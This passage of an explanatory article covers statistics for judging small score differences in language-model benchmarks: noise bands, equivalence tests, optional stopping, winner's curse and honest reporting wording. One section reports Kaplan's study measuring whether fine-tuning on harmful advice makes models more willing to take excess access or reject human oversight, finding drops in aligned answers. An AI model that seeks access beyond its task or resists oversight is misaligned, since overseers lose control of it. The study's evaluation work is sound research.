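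The bias can also differ between the models being compared. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, for a version of the ECE with squared gaps, the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A small sample can therefore make the more accurate of two equally well-calibrated models look better calibrated. Changing the number of bins helps only partly. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. According to theoretical work cited in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the error of a binned ECE falls only with the cube root of the number of items. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many items, whereas halving the error of an average takes four times as many.

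The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is a simpler choice for a small benchmark. It needs no bins and has one value per item, so the researcher can use the paired formula. But it also depends on how well the forecasts distinguish between outcomes, so it measures something slightly different from calibration alone.

### A calibration test with a published power estimate

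*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) asked six models how many species belong to various groups of birds. For each group, the models gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true number 80% of the time. Each model got 54 questions, but DanRKAlex had estimated beforehand that separating Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.8 would take about 1,000. After seeing the results, DanRKAlex estimated that separating Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000.

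If both estimates assume the usual 80% power, a test with 54 questions had about a 10% chance of detecting the first difference and a 7% chance of detecting the second. Even if there were no real difference, the test would give a statistically significant result 5% of the time. The figure of 3,000 is uncertain because it depends on the measured difference, as DanRKAlex points out.

An earlier version of the post *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know* reported in its summary that Sonnet 5 was "coherent and right" in 22 of 28 cases and Opus in 19. Even if the two models had differed on only three cases, all in Sonnet's favour, the exact test would give p = 0.25. The same post says much of the result is noise, and the later version omits this comparison.

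Some findings need far fewer questions. A family of birds can't have fewer species than a genus within it, so a single pair of answers can prove a model inconsistent without any answer key. DanRKAlex found two strict violations, both by Claude Haiku 4.5, which show that this model can contradict itself but not how often it does. A calibration score may mislead even with enough data. On this benchmark, GPT-4o ranked best calibrated by ECE because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy.

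### Stopping when the result looks good

A researcher who can't tell in advance how many items she needs might add them in batches and stop when the delta becomes significant. This makes false findings much more likely, because each check can produce a significant result by luck. Suppose reflection has no effect and she tests the result after every 40 items. The probability of at least one significant result is 5% after the first check, 14% after five and 19% after ten. If she kept adding items indefinitely, she would eventually find one. She would also tend to stop when the delta happened to be unusually far from zero, so the reported effect would be too large.

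Choosing the best of several finished results has a similar effect. Messing calculated how much a developer could gain by submitting 27 equally good versions of a chatbot to a ranking and publishing only the highest score. With one judge and one prompt, the expected gain was 56 points in Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced it to 32 points.

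The simplest protection is to fix the number of items in advance and test once. Researchers who want to check results as they go can use a stricter threshold that stays valid however often they look. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that this multiplied the required number of items by 2.15. At that rate, the researcher would need to budget for about 570 items instead of 267, although she could stop sooner if the real difference were large.

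## How to read a small difference between two scores

The researcher in the invented example measured a 10-point gain from the reflection prompt. To conclude that reflection improves her model's self-knowledge, she needs four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

| Premise | What would defeat it | Her evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain | A delta inside the noise band | Fails: the band is ±18 points |
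| Another competent judge would also find a gain | A judge that favours reflective prose | Unknown, because only one judge marked the forecasts |
| She didn't pick this comparison because it looked good | Other prompts or scoring rules that she tried and left out | Holds if she tried only these two prompts |
| A higher score means more self-knowledge | A gain from general knowledge of AI assistants, or from forecasts that are easier to mark as right | Unknown, because she ran no controls |

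More items could help show that a small difference between two scores isn't due to chance, but they wouldn't rule out judge bias or selective reporting. A second judge would help test for bias, though both judges could favor careful prose. Readers can't check for selective reporting unless the researcher reports everything she tried.

The last premise is about what the score means, and even a precise score can mean less than it seems to. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had each model fill in a 68-item questionnaire as those people. The best model scored 0.81 out of 1 for statistical similarity to the human answers. A statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82. So a high similarity score was not evidence that a model understood the people it was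 imitating.

Making scores more repeatable doesn't guarantee that they measure what they are meant to. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand compared judges with human experts on a set of machine-written summaries. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's τ) only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Inside the band means unresolved

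A measured difference inside the noise band doesn't show that the real difference is zero. The researcher's data are consistent with anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 28, so they support neither "reflection makes no difference" nor "reflection helps".

To show that two conditions are about equal, a researcher needs an equivalence test. She first sets a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. Then she runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain as large as the margin and the other to rule out a loss as large. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% on its own side.

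Suppose she had decided in advance that differences under 5 points wouldn't matter. Her 90% interval runs from about −5 to +25, so she can't show equivalence. Even a measured delta of exactly zero wouldn't have been enough, because with 40 items the interval extends about 15 points in each direction. If the real difference is zero and she wants an 80% chance of passing both tests with a margin m, she needs

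n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × V / m² = 8.56 × 0.35 / 0.05², or about 1,200 items.

The 1.28 allows for a 10% chance of bad luck in each direction. If the real difference isn't zero, she needs more items because the difference is closer to the margin.

Published claims of equivalence often lack this evidence. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, such as a quantised one, works as well as the original. None declared in advance a margin, the largest difference that would still count as equivalent. Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can make it wide enough to contain the interval.

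Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was marked right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that 2,730 problems would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points if the real difference is zero. But the formula uses a normal quantile of 0.84 instead of 1.28, so the chance of passing both one-sided tests for equivalence is only about 60%. An 80% chance would take about 3,800 problems.

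Models with equal scores can also behave differently. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. Two prompts could similarly produce the same self-knowledge score but lead to correct forecasts for different situations.

A difference can be detectable but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models showed detectable gaps between the two languages. None exceeded 4.8 points, and all passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The largest gap would have failed with a margin of 3 points, so the conclusion depends heavily on what the margin is for. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified a margin of 5 points for differences among eight top-scoring models by comparing it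 with the 30 to 48 points that separated them from the next group.

### Null tests and the drift instrument

A null test compares two samples from the same condition, where the real difference is known to be zero. If the researcher repeated the plain prompt and ten marks changed, six for the better and four for the worse (these numbers are also invented), she would measure a difference of 5 points between identical conditions, half the gain she measured for reflection.

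Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built null tests and equivalence bounds into a method for finding out whether further training has changed how a model tends to behave. Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Each trained version then faced three sets of questions:

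- 30 on self-interest, such as whether it would take more access than its task needs
- 30 on whether it would accept human oversight
- 35 harmful requests

Each question in the first two sets came in six wordings. A larger model classified every reply as aligned or not. Drift was the difference between a version's share of aligned replies and the share for the version trained only on correct answers.

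Every version answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points, and the average signed difference over 40 such pairs was 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 pairs, which matches the expected 5%. But with only 40 pairs, the true rate of false alarms could be from about 1% to 17%.

A null test captures only part of the noise in a real comparison. Both samples come from the same model, so the test can't show the effect of a judge preferring one model's style, or of two models handling particular questions differently. Kaplan cites the null test as direct evidence that a fixed judge's biases cancel, but it shows this only for an unchanged model. A changed model may also write differently, in which case the biases may not cancel. Anand's null test has the same limit. Its false-positive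 rate was only 2.5%, but each pair of samples came from the same system, so the test couldn't reveal whether the judge favours one system over another.

A method that always reported zero would pass every null test, so a method also needs to detect a change that is known to exist. Training on entirely harmful advice lowered Qwen's share of aligned self-interest answers by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) had used the same kind of check. Its method detected two known losses of quality and ranked them correctly, but both were about twice as large as predicted, which Kaplan attributes to different settings and an added set of problems.

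Kaplan reported findings of no drift as a bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the version of Qwen trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful, the bound on self-interest was ±3 points. For some other comparisons, 30 questions were too few to rule out a drift of 5 points, and Kaplan says only that the test detected no drift. By the same method, the researcher's bound would be about ±25 points.

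The ±3 is narrower than it should be, because the two versions ran on different servers and readings varied by up to about 3 points between servers. In the worst case the bound would be ±6, which exceeds the 5 points Kaplan used as a reference. Kaplan hadn't set that reference as a formal margin before measuring, but reporting the bound lets readers apply their own margin.

The bound also holds only for the settings of the test, in which Qwen reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same trained version gave 30 points fewer aligned answers than the version trained on correct advice. The ±3 bound therefore doesn't show that the training changed nothing.

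### The best of many conditions

If the researcher had tried 16 reflective prompts, none of which helped, and had reported only the best, that prompt could still have appeared to help. The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly because of luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the largest of four.

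About half the variance of her delta comes from the plain prompt's score, which every comparison would share. The other half varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 9.3/√2, or 6.6 points. On average, the best of 16 useless prompts would therefore score about 1.77 × 6.6, or 12 points, above the plain prompt, and the best of four would score about 7 points above it. A gain of 10 points is ordinary for a prompt chosen this way.

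In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled this excess to the full number of tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points.

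On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, and 13 models were too close to the top to tell apart. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Those seven increases were not necessarily luck, because each previous record was also the best of many scores, so some of the inflation cancels.

The effect is much larger when the same few items are used both to choose a version and to report its score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and kept any version that scored higher. When they used 16 items to choose, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 separate ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

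The simplest remedy is to make the choice using one set of items and report the score on another. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions again on 64 fresh items, the average bias disappeared, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Similarly, after a preliminary run showed the clearest shifts on self-interest and oversight, Kaplan wrote new questions on both subjects for the main study, and the drop on self-interest shrank from about 18 points to 12.

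*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which candidate scored highest on the items tested from how well the whole process of searching and choosing will do on new items. Readers of a winning score tend to confuse the two. The paper's method splits the items many times, weights the candidates by their scores on one part and evaluates them on the other. In its experiments, reporting the winner's original score sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning a prompt had helped.

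If the researcher has no fresh items, she can use a stricter threshold. Holm's method compares the smallest of 16 p-values with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė applied it to their human data, the number of scales on which managers and other employees differed clearly fell from nine of 12 to seven. But the correction works only if she counts every prompt she tried, including the ones she abandoned early.

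### Overlaps, thresholds and exaggeration

A difference between two scores can exceed the noise even when their intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that there is no difference. Suppose the researcher had found the same percentages with 200 items. The intervals would overlap, at 58% to 72% for the plain prompt and 69% to 81% for reflection, but the gain of 10 points would still lie outside the delta's noise band of about ±8. Checking for overlap is too cautious a test even for unrelated scores, and it also ignores the benefit of pairing.

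A difference just outside the band is only slightly stronger evidence than one just inside it. If reflection had improved 11 of the 40 items and worsened three, the delta would be 20 points, just outside the band of ±18. The exact test would give p = 0.057 and its mid-p version 0.035, on opposite sides of the usual threshold. Small scoring decisions can also change borderline results. When Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, the main findings stayed the same, but three results that had narrowly excluded zero no longer did.

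Treating the threshold as a sharp cutoff also leads people to compare whether results passed it rather than how large the effects were. If reflection raised one model's score by 20 points and another's by 10, a paper might report that reflection works on the first model but not the second, even though the 10-point difference between the gains is well within its noise band of about ±25 points.

Differences that barely reach statistical significance tend to be larger than the real effect. Suppose reflection really improves the score by 5 points. With 40 items, the researcher would get a significant result only about 8% of the time, because the measured difference would have to exceed 18 points. Her significant gains would average about 22 points, more than four times the real effect. About one in 13 of her significant results would show a drop instead of a gain.

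Even a real difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would go undetected half the time, although some papers, including Anand's, call this the minimum detectable difference.

### Published improvements and the noise

Anand also compared the improvements that researchers publish with the noise in benchmarks that use a judge. Anand sampled 320 of the 628 papers found with five fixed search queries, and 227 of the 320 compared systems using a judge. Sixty of the improvements were on point scales that could be converted to a range of 0 to 5. Their median was 0.28 points, and the middle half ran from 0.13 to 0.63.

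MT-Bench was the only benchmark with enough of these improvements to compare directly. Anand's noise floor for it (1.96 standard errors with one judge and one run) was 0.54 points at its usual 80 items. All 17 recovered improvements were smaller than that, with a median of 0.17 points. Among 53 published differences in win rate, the median was 7 percentage points, and 37 were below the floor for direct comparisons.

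Only 19.8% of the papers stated whether their authors had repeated the evaluation. A language model coded the papers, and Anand checked its coding against that of a person who coded 30 papers without seeing the model's answers. The person found such a statement in 16.7% of those papers and the model in 20.0%. Anand treats 19.8% as an upper limit because the count includes papers that repeated a comparison only to swap the order of the answers.

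According to Anand, most of the 60 improvements came from one-off tests whose noise nobody has measured. Applying the floors from the public benchmarks to all of them puts 60% to 73% below the noise. Anand considers this an upper limit because many papers used more items or better marking instructions. The MT-Bench floor comes from the general rubric and all nine judges, not just the six current ones. With MT-Bench's own instructions, the floor at 30 items fell from 0.61 to 0.56 on matched data, which is still more than three times the median improvement.

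The floor applies to claims about judges in general, and a claim about one named judge would have a lower floor. An improvement below the floor may still be real. Anand's audit is good evidence that many published gains are too small for their tests to establish, but it doesn't show how many are false.

One of Anand's own conclusions, that fuller disclosure goes with sturdier results, rests on a difference too small to support it. Among the 35 papers that named both their judge and their number of items, 40% of the improvements exceeded the MT-Bench floor, against 24% among the other 25 papers. With so few papers, the noise band is about ±24 points, which is wider than the 16-point gap.

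### Authors who measure their own noise

Some papers identify which of their score differences readers should ignore. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants use a stored fact when a question doesn't mention it, such as a nut allergy when the user asks for a macaron recipe. When they gave six memory systems a stronger component for searching stored facts, five scored 1.6 to 6.4 points higher on the 125 tasks and one scored 3.2 points lower. A single score was uncertain by 4 to 5 points, so they read the "aggregate direction as real and the per-system ordering as noise".

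The claimed ordering is right, but the evidence for the direction is weaker. Even if the six systems were independent, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance 22% of the time. A second measure, how often the needed fact reached the model, gives stronger evidence for the direction. It rose for all six systems, and a split that uneven would occur by chance 3% of the time.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured noise by giving models the same questionnaire repeatedly. Random variation produced an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. The average isn't zero because they measured the size of each shift and ignored its direction, so random shifts couldn't cancel. When they changed only the gender in a profile, the effect was below this level in seven of the 37 models. An effect slightly above 0.09 could still be due to chance, because 0.09 is the average noise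 and not its upper limit.

In the ranking, most models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 for similarity to humans. The 95% intervals were about 0.04 wide on average, so the general order was clear but many neighbours were too close to separate. The study also checked whether the models' answers grouped the questions as human answers do. Even a high score on this check could be no better than chance. On a questionnaire about work engagement, shuffling the questions could by chance match the scores of ten models, one of them as high as 0.86 out of 1.

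### When small evidence is enough

A small test can establish a large effect. In the study by Li and colleagues, the model answered 84% of the 125 questions correctly when it was given the needed fact, and at most 16% when a memory system had to find the fact. The intervals, 77% to 89% and 11% to 23%, are far apart. The same model wrote and judged the answers, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is the most serious weakness in their method. Bias in the judge could easily explain a difference of a few points, but is unlikely to explain the 68-point difference here.

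Small deltas can also guide cheap decisions. If the researcher must choose one of two prompts today and they cost the same to run, the one with the higher score is the better bet, unless she has reason to think that such changes usually do harm. For a single new prompt, Hu and Tang's model gives the threshold above which switching pays on average:

threshold = −μ × e² / s²,

where μ is the average real effect of changes of this kind, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and e is the standard error of the measured delta. If μ is zero, any positive delta is enough. If reflective prompts usually cost 3 points, with a standard deviation of 5 (both invented), the threshold is 3 × 9.3²/5², or about 10 points, and her result is a toss-up.

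In Hu and Tang's experiments, keeping every change that scored higher did as well over whole runs as the stricter rules they tried. But adopting a prompt doesn't justify claiming its measured gain. If the average effect were zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate of the real gain behind a measured gain of 10 points would be about 2 points.

Several weak results can add up to a strong one. Suppose four other researchers repeated her comparison with 40 new situations each, and the five deltas, including hers, were 10, 14, 6, 12 and 8 points. Each falls within its own band of ±18 points. Their average is 10, with a standard error of 9.3/√5, or 4.2 points, and an interval from about +2 to +18, which excludes zero. If the studies differed in precision, the average would weight each delta by the inverse of its squared standard error.

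Combining studies works only if the average includes all of them, even those with disappointing results. It also doesn't remove an error the studies share, such as one judge's preference for reflective prose.

### Wording for three kinds of result

A report of a score difference should give both scores, the number of items, the interval for the difference, the names of the model and the judge, and the number of conditions the researchers tried. The wordings below are for three versions of the invented example, each with 26 of 40 forecasts right under the plain prompt.

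| Position of the delta | Result with reflection | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the band | 30 of 40 right | "Reflection scored 10 points higher (95% interval −8 to +28). This test can't tell whether reflection helps, harms or makes no difference." |
| Near the edge | 34 of 40 right, with 11 items better and 3 worse | "Reflection scored 20 points higher (95% interval +3 to +37, exact p = 0.057). This suggests a benefit, but the measured gain may be too large and needs a repeat on new situations." |
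| Well outside the band | 38 of 40 right, with 13 items better and 1 worse | "Reflection scored 30 points higher (95% interval +14 to +46). It raised this model's score under this judge. Whether it improved self-knowledge depends on a second judge and on controls for general knowledge." |
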